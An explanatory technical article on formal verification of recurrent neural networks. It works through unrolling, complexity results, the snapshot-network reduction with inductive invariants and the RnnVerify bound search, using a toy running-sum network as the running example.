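# Verifying recurrent neural networks without unrolling, and what the proofs guarantee about generalisation

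## Recurrent networks, verification and the cost of unrolling

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. Developers have used such networks for speech recognition, machine translation and control, where the right output often depends on what came earlier. Formally verifying a network means proving that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. For a recurrent network, the proof has to cover whole sequences. The standard approach is to unroll the network by copying it once per time step and chaining the copies into one large network without memory, then run an existing verification tool on the result. The unrolled network soon becomes too large for the tool to handle, so several research groups have looked for direct methods, which analyse a recurrent network without unrolling it.

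### Networks with and without memory

Once training has fixed its weights, a feed-forward network has no memory of earlier inputs, so the same input always gives the same output. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and most of the computation in a proof goes into handling these two cases.

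Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a basic recurrent network by two such layers and a starting state h_0. At time step t one layer combines the old hidden state with the current input x_t, and the other computes the output y_t from the new hidden state:

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

y_t = g(V h_t + c)

The weights W, U and V and the constants b and c stay the same at every step. Only the hidden state changes. (Some papers call the parts that store it memory units.)

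A very small example comes from Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Their toy network has one input, one hidden value and one output, with all the weights equal to 1:

h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and output h_t

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 it runs as follows.

| Step | Input x_t | Old state h_{t-1} | Sum | New state and output h_t |
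|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The network computes a running total that cannot fall below zero. Given the same four numbers in reverse order, its states are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2. The input 0.5 produced the output 0.5 in the original order and 2 in reverse, so checking single inputs is not enough.

### Queries, proofs and approximations

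A verification query consists of a condition P on the inputs, a network N and a condition Q on the outputs. By convention, Q describes a violation of the property, so the task is to determine whether some input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

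Jacoby and colleagues give a feed-forward example that amounts to the function ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Inputs of at most 5 do not always give outputs below 20. The query for a counterexample is SAT, because the input −10 gives exactly 20. A few trials with positive inputs might miss this, since positive inputs up to 5 never give more than 5.

For a recurrent network the query also needs a horizon, T_max, the largest number of time steps it covers. One such query for the toy network is whether the output can reach 16 at any step when every input is between −3 and 3 and the horizon is 5.

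It cannot. The old state is never negative, so adding x_t and applying the ReLU can raise it by at most ReLU(x_t), which is at most 3. Hence h_t ≤ h_{t-1} + 3. Starting from 0, the state is at most 15 after five steps, so the query is UNSAT. This bound is exact, since five inputs of 3 reach 15.

That argument rests on an inductive invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and, if it holds at one step, provably holds at the next. Here the condition is h_t ≤ 3t. The weaker-looking condition h_t ≤ 15 is true at all five steps but is not inductive, because a state of 15 followed by an input of 3 would give 18. Invariants are hard to find partly because a condition can be true of everything the network does within the horizon without being inductive.

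A sound verification method never reports a false property as proved. A complete method, given enough time and memory, settles every query it accepts with either a proof or a real counterexample. Many methods are sound but incomplete because they analyse an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the simplified model cannot violate a property, neither can the network, but a violation in the simplified model may be one that the network cannot produce. Suppose an analysis of the toy network has established only that the state before the fifth step lies between 0 and 14, when the true maximum is 12. A state of 14 and an input of 3 give 17, which looks like a violation, but no allowed sequence produces it. This is called a spurious counterexample, and the remedy is a tighter approximation.

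### What a proof about a network can be a proof of

Before anyone can verify a property, someone has to write it down. Bollig remarks that a formula for which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard to write, and that anyone who had it would probably not need the network. Researchers have mostly settled for properties they can state. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Formally, for a given input x and a tolerance δ, every x′ within δ of x receives the same label as x. If the tolerance applies to each number in the input separately, the allowed inputs form a box around x. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that certifying robustness is then exactly a query of the kind above. For a sequence, the box covers every time step.

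Robustness is related to generalisation, but the relation is loose, partly because people use "generalisation" to mean several different things. Jacoby and colleagues use it in the ordinary machine-learning sense of good performance on inputs outside the training examples. They credit this for part of the success of recurrent networks, but point out that many of these networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which have been changed slightly and deliberately to cause a wrong answer. A proof can completely settle a version of generalisation to unseen inputs. The UNSAT answer for the toy network covers all of the infinitely many sequences of five numbers between −3 and 3, including those never tested. It covers nothing outside that range, where five inputs of 3.5, for example, give 17.5.

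Generalisation to longer sequences is a separate question that arises only for networks with memory. With the same inputs allowed, the toy network reaches 18 after six steps, so the property fails one step beyond the horizon of 5, even though the proof for that horizon was correct. Ruling out such failures requires an unbounded guarantee, which is a proof for sequences of every length. No such proof can exist for this property because it fails at six steps.

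Generalisation from a sample to the population it came from is a statistical claim. Suppose a verifier proves a speaker-recognition network robust around 90 of 100 recordings. Each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one recording. Whether the result supports an estimate of about 90% for all recordings depends on how the 100 were chosen, however rigorous the proofs are.

Good test accuracy does not establish any of this. If the threshold in the toy query is lowered from 16 to 14, violations exist. For example, five inputs of 2.9 reach 14.5. Suppose the network is then tested on random sequences, with each input uniform between −3 and 3. A sequence reaches 14 only if its five inputs fall short of 3 by no more than 1 in total, which happens about once in 933,000 draws. Ten thousand random tests would all pass with a probability of about 99%, yet someone looking for a violation could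 find one immediately by increasing every input. Adversarial inputs are the same kind of failure in networks where it is less obvious how to change the input. They can lie very close to inputs that the network handles correctly, so a network can have high accuracy on a test set and still fail right next to each test point.

A test set also contains only sequences of certain lengths. Test accuracy does give a fair estimate of accuracy on future inputs, with a margin of error, provided that those inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which an attacker's inputs do not.

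### Unrolling step by step

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, worked out unrolling as a verification method and implemented it in a tool called RNSVerify. The idea is easiest to see on the toy network. Fix the number of steps, say five, and write out each step with its own variables:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1)

h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + x_2)

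h_3 = ReLU(h_2 + x_3)

h_4 = ReLU(h_3 + x_4)

h_5 = ReLU(h_4 + x_5)

These five lines describe a feed-forward network. Its input is the whole sequence, given at once as a list of five numbers. The hidden value at each of the five time steps is now a separate node, one in each of five successive layers, and every layer repeats the original weights. The network keeps no state between uses, so any tool for feed-forward networks can be applied to it.

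x_5 enters at the start, although only the fifth layer needs it. If each layer connects only to the next, the earlier layers must carry the later inputs forward until they are used. Akintunde and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In "Input on Start", the first layer multiplies all the inputs by the input weights U, and the later layers pass the results along until the right copy adds them in. In "Input on Demand", the layers pass the raw inputs along, and each copy applies U to its own input. The carried values must stay unchanged, but an ordinary ReLU node would turn −1 into 0. Nodes without an activation function avoid this problem. Bollig describes replacing them with pairs of ReLU nodes, which also works because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

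Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions compute the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of the chosen length. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the k-th layer contains the hidden state h_k. Unrolling therefore introduces no approximation, and any counterexample found in the unrolled network also holds for the recurrent network. However, the unrolled network only handles sequences of the chosen length, so one built for five steps cannot take a sixth input.

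RNSVerify translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 according to whether it is inactive or active. The tool treats the network as the controller of an environment and checks statements such as "after k steps, this condition holds". Akintunde and colleagues prove the procedure sound and complete for bounded runs. In their experiment a recurrent network with 16 hidden units tries to keep a pendulum upright. For one of the properties the tool returned a three-step counterexample in which the network starts with the pendulum at rest and upright, pushes the same way every time, and lets it fall past the permitted angle. (The pendulum in the proof is itself a piecewise-linear approximation of the simulated one, so the exactness concerns the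 network.)

The constraint problems grow quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Multiplying the number of steps by eight multiplies the number of variables by about 18 under Input on Demand and about 41 under Input on Start. Part of this growth is specific to control, where the network computes an action at every step from the whole history so far. RNSVerify adds a new unrolling for each action, first of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, so eight steps involve 36 copies of the recurrent layer. The waiting inputs account for much of the rest. Under Input on Start, each one takes up 16 numbers, one per hidden unit. Under Input on Demand, it takes up only two, for the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

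Unrolling adds fewer nodes when the query concerns a single run. Jacoby and colleagues count (t − 1)·n extra nodes for t steps and n memory units, so the number grows linearly with the length of the run. That growth would be tolerable if verification time also grew linearly with network size.

### Why size matters so much

Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

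Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original proof used a violating input as the proposed solution, without showing that such an input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, each ReLU outputs either a plain sum or 0, so the whole network is linear and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a violating input exists. The difficulty lies in choosing the list, since a network with m ReLUs has 2^m possible lists. If m stays below a fixed bound, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

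The unrolled toy network has five ReLUs, so there are 32 lists of active and inactive units. When all five are active, the last output is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5, with a maximum of 15, and no other list gives a higher maximum. Sixteen hidden units over eight steps make 128 ReLUs even in a single run, which gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, lists. Practical solvers discard most of these in bulk, so they can run far faster than the count suggests. But each additional time step adds more ReLUs, which in the worst case multiplies the work.

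The hardness proof encodes 3SAT problems as networks. Solving a 3SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. For values a, b and c that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has one such unit per clause, with 1 − a in place of a where the clause contains a negation, and a final node that adds the units up. Its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the values solve the problem. The inputs are real numbers, so a further unit has to restrict them to 0 and 1. The version of this unit in the 2017 proof also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(½ − r) + ReLU(r − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1. With this encoding, a fast verifier could solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange also show that the hardness remains for networks with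 one layer and a single output.

The discussion above concerns the search for a violation. A safety proof requires deciding that no violation exists, which Bollig notes is coNP-complete. A violation comes with short evidence that anyone can check, but nobody knows of equally short evidence that would work for every UNSAT answer.

Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty of verification depends on the number of steps. They study a small ReLU network that takes its own output as its next input, which makes it a recurrent network with a choice of starting state and no further inputs. Even if no layer has more than four neurons, deciding whether the network reaches a given region within T steps is NP-complete when T counts in full towards the size of the problem, as it does once the network has been unrolled. If T is written in binary, a million steps take up only twenty digits, and the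 problem becomes complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

### Two ways to be direct

These results also apply to direct methods. For unbounded sequences, no method can be sound, complete and certain to finish on all recurrent networks, so each one must lack at least one of these properties, usually completeness. Direct methods can still avoid the single enormous query that contains every time step.

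Some direct methods replace the network's history with a bound on the hidden state, then check a single step under that bound. The hand proof did this with h_t ≤ 3t, and the snapshot network of Jacoby and colleagues does it mechanically. The size of the query then no longer depends on the horizon, but a person or a program must find a bound that is both inductive and tight enough to prove the property.

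Other direct methods still advance step by step, but keep only a description of the hidden states possible at the current step. For the toy network, this description is an interval, which runs from 0 to 3 after one step, 0 to 6 after two, and 0 to 15 after five. Each update uses one copy of the network, and the analysis can then discard the old interval. Each step adds to the work rather than multiplying it, and any overestimate of the possible states carries over into the next step.

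## Replacing memory with an invariant: the snapshot network

At any single time step, a recurrent network computes in the same way as a feed-forward network whose inputs are the current element of the sequence and the values stored at the previous step. The verification query already limits the current element. Jacoby and colleagues treat the stored values as ordinary inputs too, and use an invariant to limit them. An existing verifier for feed-forward networks can then accept the resulting query.

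### Building the snapshot network

The construction starts from a query with an input condition P, a recurrent network N, an output condition Q and a horizon T_max. It has four steps:

1. Add an input t to the network to represent the time step.
2. Replace each memory unit with an input neuron, and connect that neuron to the rest of the network with the memory unit's old weights.
3. Add two conditions to P: that t lies between 1 and T_max, and an invariant I that bounds each memory input in terms of t.
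4. Leave Q unchanged.

Jacoby and colleagues call the result a snapshot network, because a solution to the new query describes a single moment in a run. For the toy network, the snapshot takes the current input x, the time t and one memory input m, which holds the previous state h_{t-1}. Its output is ReLU(m + x).

The input t is not connected to the rest of the network and is there only so that the invariant can refer to it. Without t, one bound on m would have to serve for all five steps, and the analysis would allow the total to be as large at the start as it can be at the end. The verifier treats t as a real number, like any other input, so the query also covers moments such as t = 2.5 that never occur in a run. These extra cases can make a proof harder to find, but a proof that covers them still holds for the steps that do occur.

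The memory inputs replace the memory units one for one, so t is the only additional neuron. Raising the horizon from 5 to 500 changes one number in one constraint. The unrolled toy network would go from 5 ReLUs to 500, while the snapshot has one ReLU in both cases. In a network with several recurrent layers, the memory inputs for a later layer skip the earlier layers, so Jacoby and colleagues slightly stretch the usual definition of a feed-forward network. A snapshot query can still be hard if the original network is large.

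### The toy query in full

The earlier hand proof used the bound h_t ≤ 3t. At step t the memory input holds the previous state, so the same bound becomes m ≤ 3(t − 1). To find out whether the output can reach 16 within five steps, the verifier looks for real numbers x, m and t that satisfy all of these conditions:

−3 ≤ x ≤ 3

1 ≤ t ≤ 5

m ≤ 3(t − 1)

ReLU(m + x) ≥ 16

Since t is at most 5, m is at most 12. This means m + x is at most 15, so the output is at most 15 and the query is UNSAT. The conditions allow impossible memory values such as m = −100, but lowering m cannot raise this network's output. In a network with negative weights, a very low stored value could produce a high output, so the invariant would also need a lower bound.

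For a horizon of 6, the only change is that t may go up to 6. Then m can be 15 and the output 18, so the query is SAT. The violation is real, since the toy network reaches 18 at its sixth step.

However, the verifier returns only values for x, m and t, such as 3, 15 and 6, without showing how the memory came to hold 15. It could also return x = 2.5, m = 13.5 and t = 5.5, even though 5.5 is not a time step. To confirm the violation, someone still has to find an input sequence that produces it, for example by testing likely inputs on the recurrent network or by unrolling the network for six steps.

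### Checking the invariant

A false bound on the memory can produce a false proof. With m ≤ 2(t − 1), for instance, the query for a horizon of 6 would be UNSAT because m could be at most 10 and the output at most 13, but the real network's output reaches 18. Jacoby and colleagues therefore also verify the bound, which they can do with the same snapshot network.

The check has two parts, as in any proof by induction. At the start, t = 1 and the memory is 0, so m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds. For the inductive step, assume that the bound holds at time t. The memory at time t + 1 will contain the hidden value that the network computes at time t, which is already one of the neurons in the snapshot. A second query can therefore look for a case in which this value breaks the next bound, 3(t + 1 − 1) = 3t:

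−3 ≤ x ≤ 3

t ≥ 1

m ≤ 3(t − 1)

ReLU(m + x) > 3t

The sum m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. Since 3t is positive, the ReLU cannot raise the value above 3t, so this query is UNSAT too and the bound is an inductive invariant. The false bound m ≤ 2(t − 1) fails the same check. With t = 1, m = 0 and x = 3, the new value is 3, which exceeds the next bound of 2.

The query needs the condition t ≥ 1. Jacoby and colleagues define time steps as natural numbers but omit the condition when they write the query. Without it, a verifier that treats t as a real number could set t = −1. The next bound would then be −3, which every ReLU output exceeds, so the verifier would reject a correct invariant.

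Some true bounds still fail the check, a familiar problem in hardware verification. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on induction proofs for hardware designs, notes that complex properties are often not inductive, and that engineers add conditions until the combination is inductive.

An example in the appendix to Jacoby and colleagues' paper turns out to have this problem. They add a second memory unit to the toy network, which keeps a running total of the first hidden value:

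s_t = ReLU(s_{t-1} + h_t)

The property to prove is that s_t stays below 60 for five steps. Since h_t ≤ 3t, the total s_t is at most 3 + 6 + … + 3t, which equals 3t(t + 1)/2. For t up to 5 this is at most 9t, so Jacoby and colleagues bound the second memory unit by 9(t − 1). With that bound, the output at step 5 is at most 36 + 15 = 51, which would prove the property.

The bound is true, but the argument for it sums over the whole history, while the second query covers only one step. At t = 4, that query allows a stored total of 27 and a new hidden value of 12. Their sum is 39, which exceeds the next bound of 36, so the check fails. In a real run, the stored total at that point is at most 18. Replacing 9 with a larger number does not help, because the check needs that number to be at least 12, and a bound of 12(t − 1) allows an output of 48 + 15 = 63 at step 5, where the true maximum is 45.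 So no bound of this form both passes the check and proves the property.

One remedy is k-induction, in which the proof assumes the condition at k consecutive steps instead of one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes whiRL 2.0, a tool that applies k-induction to networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Three steps are enough for the running total. If the stored total at step 2 is within its limit of 9, the next three steps add at most 6, 9 and 12, which brings the maximum to exactly 36. But the query now contains three consecutive steps, which means unrolling the network three times.

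### Why an UNSAT answer carries over

Jacoby and colleagues state as a lemma that the reduction is sound: if I is an invariant and the snapshot query is UNSAT, then the original query is also UNSAT. They omit the proof, which is a short induction.

Suppose every input must satisfy the same condition p, and a violation is any step at which the output satisfies a condition q. Let I(m, t) be the invariant, and assume it has passed both parts of the check. Let the recurrent network run on any allowed input sequence x_1, x_2, …, x_T, where T is at most T_max. Let m_t be the memory's contents at the start of step t, so m_1 = 0 and m_{t+1} = h_t.

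The invariant holds at every step of this run:

- At step 1 it holds because the first part of the check established I(0, 1).
- Suppose that it holds at some step t before the last. The recurrent network computes h_t from x_t and m_t. Given the same two values, the snapshot network computes the same h_t, because it has the same weights. If I(h_t, t + 1) were false, then x_t, m_t and t would together be a solution to the second query. That query is UNSAT, so I(h_t, t + 1) is true. Since m_{t+1} = h_t, the invariant holds at step t + 1.

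Suppose that the run violated the property at some step s. The input x_s satisfies p, I(m_s, s) holds, and s lies between 1 and T_max. On these values the snapshot network gives the same output as the recurrent network, and that output satisfies q. So x_s, m_s and s would solve the snapshot query. Since that query has no solution, the violation cannot exist.

Because the proof works for an arbitrary allowed sequence, an UNSAT answer covers every sequence in the input set, at every length up to T_max, including sequences the network has never been run on.

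The proof also depends on the memory starting at 0. If a developer doesn't reset the memory between sequences, the guarantee covers only the first sequence. For example, a toy network that starts with 2 in its memory reaches 17 after five inputs of 3.

The horizon appears only as an upper limit on t. If both queries stay UNSAT without that limit, the same induction covers sequences of every length, but this requires a suitable invariant.

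### Why a SAT answer may not

The converse of the lemma is false. The induction shows that every memory value the network can produce satisfies the invariant, but the invariant may also allow values the network cannot produce. A solution that uses one of these values is a spurious counterexample.

The simplest cause is a bound that is correct but loose. The toy network satisfies m ≤ 4(t − 1), and this bound passes the check. But it allows m = 16 at step 5, so the snapshot query is SAT even though no real run reaches 16. For a bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1), the check requires α to be at least 3, and the proof requires 4α + 3 < 16, so α must satisfy 3 ≤ α < 3.25. This range is narrow even for a network with one hidden value, so much of the practical work is searching for a good bound.

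Even the tightest possible bounds on individual memory units are sometimes too loose. For example, a network might have two memory units that store ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x is the previous input, and output their sum. The output is then |x|, so with inputs between −3 and 3 it never exceeds 3. Each unit can hold any value from 0 to 3, so a snapshot query that bounds them separately allows both to be 3 at once, which gives an output of 6. This cannot happen, because at least one unit is always 0, but tightening either bound would exclude values that the unit can hold.

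Adding the condition that the two stored values sum to at most 3 removes the spurious counterexample. This condition is also inductive, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never more than 3 for the allowed inputs. The soundness proof allows invariants that relate memory units to one another, but Jacoby and colleagues' tool bounds each unit separately. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such independent intervals, or boxes in higher dimensions, as typical of formal methods and calls them coarse.

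A SAT answer alone is therefore inconclusive. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, write that invariant methods scale better than unrolling but can return "unknown". Methods that advance step by step with approximations have a similar difficulty. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, still treat the accumulation of approximation errors over time as the central problem. They split an interval into cases, because a ReLU's output is exact once its input is known to be positive or negative. Splitting would not help with the loose bound m ≤ 4(t − 1), however, because the snapshot query already treats the toy network's only ReLU exactly. The error comes from the set of memory values that the bound allows.

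### Which properties fit

The snapshot contains only one moment, so it suits properties in which the same constraints apply to every time step, which Jacoby and colleagues call time-agnostic. In such a property, the inputs satisfy one set of linear constraints at every time step (a conjunction), and the outputs satisfy another set at one or more time steps (a disjunction). The toy query has this form. A requirement that a particular input be at least 10 at step 7 does not, and the snapshot cannot express it because it has no separate input for step 7.

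Jacoby and colleagues describe several extensions:

- The limits on the inputs and outputs can be linear in t. For example, the input at step t may have to lie between 4t and 5t.
- The query can concern one fixed time step. If the condition 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 becomes t = 4, the toy snapshot shows that the output cannot reach 13 at step 4, although it can at step 5.
- The constraints can be piecewise linear, such as the condition that the larger of two inputs is at least 5t. This may take extra neurons. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), one additional ReLU is enough in this case.
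- Other constraints are possible if a piecewise-linear approximation errs on the safe side. If two inputs must lie in a disc of radius 3, the analysis can use the square that encloses the disc, and a proof for the square covers the disc as well.

A property can fit the format and still be hard to prove. If the toy network's inputs can be as large as 5t, its running total can grow with the square of t, which causes the same problem for a linear invariant as the second memory unit did.

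Conditions that connect different time steps are harder to handle. If at most one of the toy network's five inputs may be positive, the state never exceeds 3. The snapshot cannot express this condition because it has only one current input and no record of earlier ones. Leaving the condition out is sound, since a proof that holds without it also holds with it, but the best available bound then returns to 15.

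This restriction also affects local robustness. Around a real recording, each time step has its own box of allowed inputs, centred on the recording's input at that step. Jacoby and colleagues' robustness queries avoid the difficulty by repeating one input vector at every step. For the toy sequence 3, −3, 3, −3, 3 with a tolerance of 0.1, the state never exceeds 3.5. But a single interval that covers all five inputs has to run from −3.1 to 3.1, which lets the state reach 15.5. An exact encoding could define the centre of the box as a piecewise-linear function of t, with a bend at nearly every step. The number of extra neurons would then grow with the length of the recording, and the query would again depend on the horizon. This approach therefore makes robustness much easier to prove for a constant input than for speech.

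### LSTM and GRU networks

Jacoby and colleagues treat only plain recurrent layers, like the one in the toy network. Many recurrent networks used in practice have gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much the network keeps and how much it overwrites. The two best-known gated designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Jacoby and colleagues suggest that their technique could extend to both, but leave this to future work. There appears to be no published version of the snapshot reduction for either.

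The first part of the construction would carry over easily, as a gated network's stored values can become inputs like any others. For GRUs, there is even a ready-made invariant. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a newly computed value c, with the gate z as the weight:

h_t = z·h_{t-1} + (1 − z)·c

The value c is the output of a tanh function, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the old state also lies between −1 and 1, then so does the average. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves that this interval is invariant for every component of the state. The bound does not depend on t, so it holds for sequences of any length. It does not depend on the GRU's weights either. With no tighter bound, a snapshot query can succeed only if the network's output is acceptable whatever its memory contains, which is often false for a network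 that relies on its memory.

The larger obstacle is the computation inside the step. Verifiers for ReLU networks rely on the network becoming linear once they fix which ReLUs are active. Gates lack this property because they use smooth S-shaped functions and multiply their outputs by other values. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), who studied whether compressing an LSTM changes its behaviour, identify these products, such as a sigmoid times a tanh, as a main source of difficulty. A piecewise-linear approximation can enclose the products, but it introduces another source of spurious counterexamples in addition to the invariant.

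Work on gated networks since 2020 has used other methods. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) follows sets of possible states through an LSTM step by step, and handling the gates requires defining a product of two such sets. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) uses an invariant set for LSTM states, but to prove the network is stable rather than to answer queries about its output. For networks in control loops, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) cites the reduction but propagates sets instead.

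*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), is probably the closest successor to the snapshot idea. They use inductive invariants to verify agents with recurrent controllers, and note that their formulation could accommodate LSTMs if linear constraints can describe or approximate the system. Their experiments use plain recurrent and feed-forward networks.

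## Searching for invariants: the RnnVerify tool and its results

The snapshot reduction needs a bound on the memory that passes the inductive check and is tight enough to prove the property. No algorithm can find such invariants in every case, so Jacoby and colleagues fix the form of the bound in advance and use a program to search for the numbers in it. Their tool, RnnVerify, proved about two thirds of the queries they gave it. It proved every query for the networks with two memory units per layer, but only 13% of the queries for a network with eight memory units in one layer. The form of the bound explains at least part of this difference.

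### Straight-line bounds

For each memory input m, RnnVerify looks for a bound of this form:

α_l(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u(t − 1)

Jacoby and colleagues call this a linear template. The memory has to stay between two straight lines with slopes α_l and α_u. At t = 1 both lines are at 0, the memory's starting value, so the first part of the inductive check holds for any slopes. Jacoby and colleagues chose straight lines mainly because most verifiers for feed-forward networks accept linear constraints directly. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a lower slope of 0 is always safe, and most of the work is in finding the upper slope.

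A proposed upper slope is too small if it fails the inductive check, and too large to prove the property if it passes the check but the snapshot query is SAT. With a single memory unit, a binary search can therefore find a suitable slope, if there is one. The search starts with a wide range and tries the midpoint. If the midpoint is too small, the search keeps the upper half of the range, and if it is too large, the lower half.

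The search runs as follows on the toy network, with the output threshold of 16, a horizon of 5 and a starting range from −100 to 100.

| Slope tried | Passes the inductive check? | Highest output allowed within 5 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | – | Too small |
| 50 | Yes | 203 | Too large |
| 25 | Yes | 103 | Too large |
| 12.5 | Yes | 53 | Too large |
| 6.25 | Yes | 28 | Too large |
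| 3.125 | Yes | 15.5 | Property proved |

The search tries six slopes and makes eleven queries. It stops as soon as a slope works, so it doesn't need to find the exact minimum of 3.

With a threshold of 14 instead of 16, the search would approach a slope of 3 and then fail, because even that slope allows an output of 15. This is correct, since the real network also reaches 15. But the search also fails when the property is true and no straight line can prove it. The pseudocode returns "False" in both cases, so "False" means only that the search found no proof.

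### When a straight line is the wrong shape

A straight line suits the toy network because its running total really can rise by 3 at every step. Many memory units do not behave like this. Consider one that keeps only half of its old value:

h_t = ReLU(½h_{t-1} + x_t)

With inputs between −3 and 3, the highest values the unit can reach are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, always below 6. The template's slope must be at least 3, because the unit can reach 3 after one step. A slope of 3 also passes the check at every later step, but by step 20 it allows a stored value of 57.

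Suppose we want to prove that this unit's output stays below 10. With a slope of 3, the snapshot query allows outputs up to 1.5(t − 1) + 3, which is 9 at step 5 and 10.5 at step 6. The template therefore proves the property for horizons up to 5 but not for longer ones, even though the property holds for sequences of every length. The constant bound m ≤ 6 would prove it for every length, since 6/2 + 3 = 6, but the template cannot express that bound because its lines have to pass through 0 at t = 1.

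Memory that grows too fast causes a different problem. If the unit doubles its old value instead of halving it, no slope α passes the check for horizons of three or more steps. At t = 2 the template allows a stored value of α, which can become 2α + 3 at the next step, where the limit is 2α. Making α larger doesn't help because it raises both sides equally.

### One layer after another

When a network has several recurrent layers with one memory unit each, Jacoby and colleagues find a bound for the first layer, use it to find a bound for the second, and so on. If the snapshot query is still SAT once every layer has a bound, they go through the layers again and try a smaller slope for each. They stop when they have a proof or when no slope can improve.

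Their example is the two-unit network from the previous section, in which s_t adds up the toy network's successive states and must stay below 60 for five steps. Their bound on its memory, 9(t − 1), is true but not inductive. It also depends on the horizon, since a true bound for 20 steps would need a slope of 31.5.

The inductive check needs a steeper line. Since the new state can be as high as 3t, a slope passes at step t only if it is at least 3t. The slope of 12 considered earlier passes up to step 4, the last step whose result a five-step run stores and uses again. Jacoby and colleagues' formulation for layers with several units imposes the condition at every step up to the horizon, so the slope has to be 15.

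With a slope of 15, the snapshot query allows a stored total of 60 and a new state of 15 at the fifth step, so the output can reach 75, which is even further from a proof than the 63 allowed by a slope of 12.

The gap widens with the horizon:

| Horizon | Smallest slope that passes at every step | Highest total the snapshot allows | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 165 |
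| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 630 |

The required slope is three times the horizon, so no single slope works for all horizons. An invariant found for five steps is not guaranteed to hold for later ones. For example, the five-step slope of 15 gives a bound of 150 after ten steps, but the real total can reach 165. Covering longer sequences requires repeating the search with a larger horizon. With no limit on the number of steps, the search would reject every slope.

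A quadratic bound would avoid this. The condition m ≤ 3t(t − 1)/2 is inductive at every step, because adding 3t to the right-hand side gives 3(t + 1)t/2, the bound for the next step. At step 5 it allows a stored total of at most 30 and an output of at most 45, which is the true maximum. However, the bound contains t², so a verifier that accepts only linear constraints cannot use it directly.

The pseudocode for the layer-by-layer search has a related problem. It starts with very loose bounds that are meant to hold, and stops if one of them fails the check. For some large number M, the starting bounds are 2Mt for the first unit and 3Mt for the second. (The pseudocode uses t here instead of t − 1.) At t = 2, the second unit can hold 6M and receive up to 4M + 3 from the first. Their sum, 10M + 3, exceeds the next bound of 9M. As written, the procedure would therefore stop on the paper's own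 example before searching. A much larger starting slope for the second layer would fix this.

### Units that feed one another

The search is harder when several memory units share a layer, because each unit's next value can depend on all the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with two units, here called a and b:

a_t = ReLU(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} − x_t)

b_t = ReLU(−a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + 2x_t)

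The inputs again lie between −3 and 3, and the horizon is 3. Jacoby and colleagues start with an upper slope of 8 for a and 0 for b. The bound on a passes the check, since 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on b fails, because b can be positive. They raise its slope to 2 and report that the bound on a then no longer holds.

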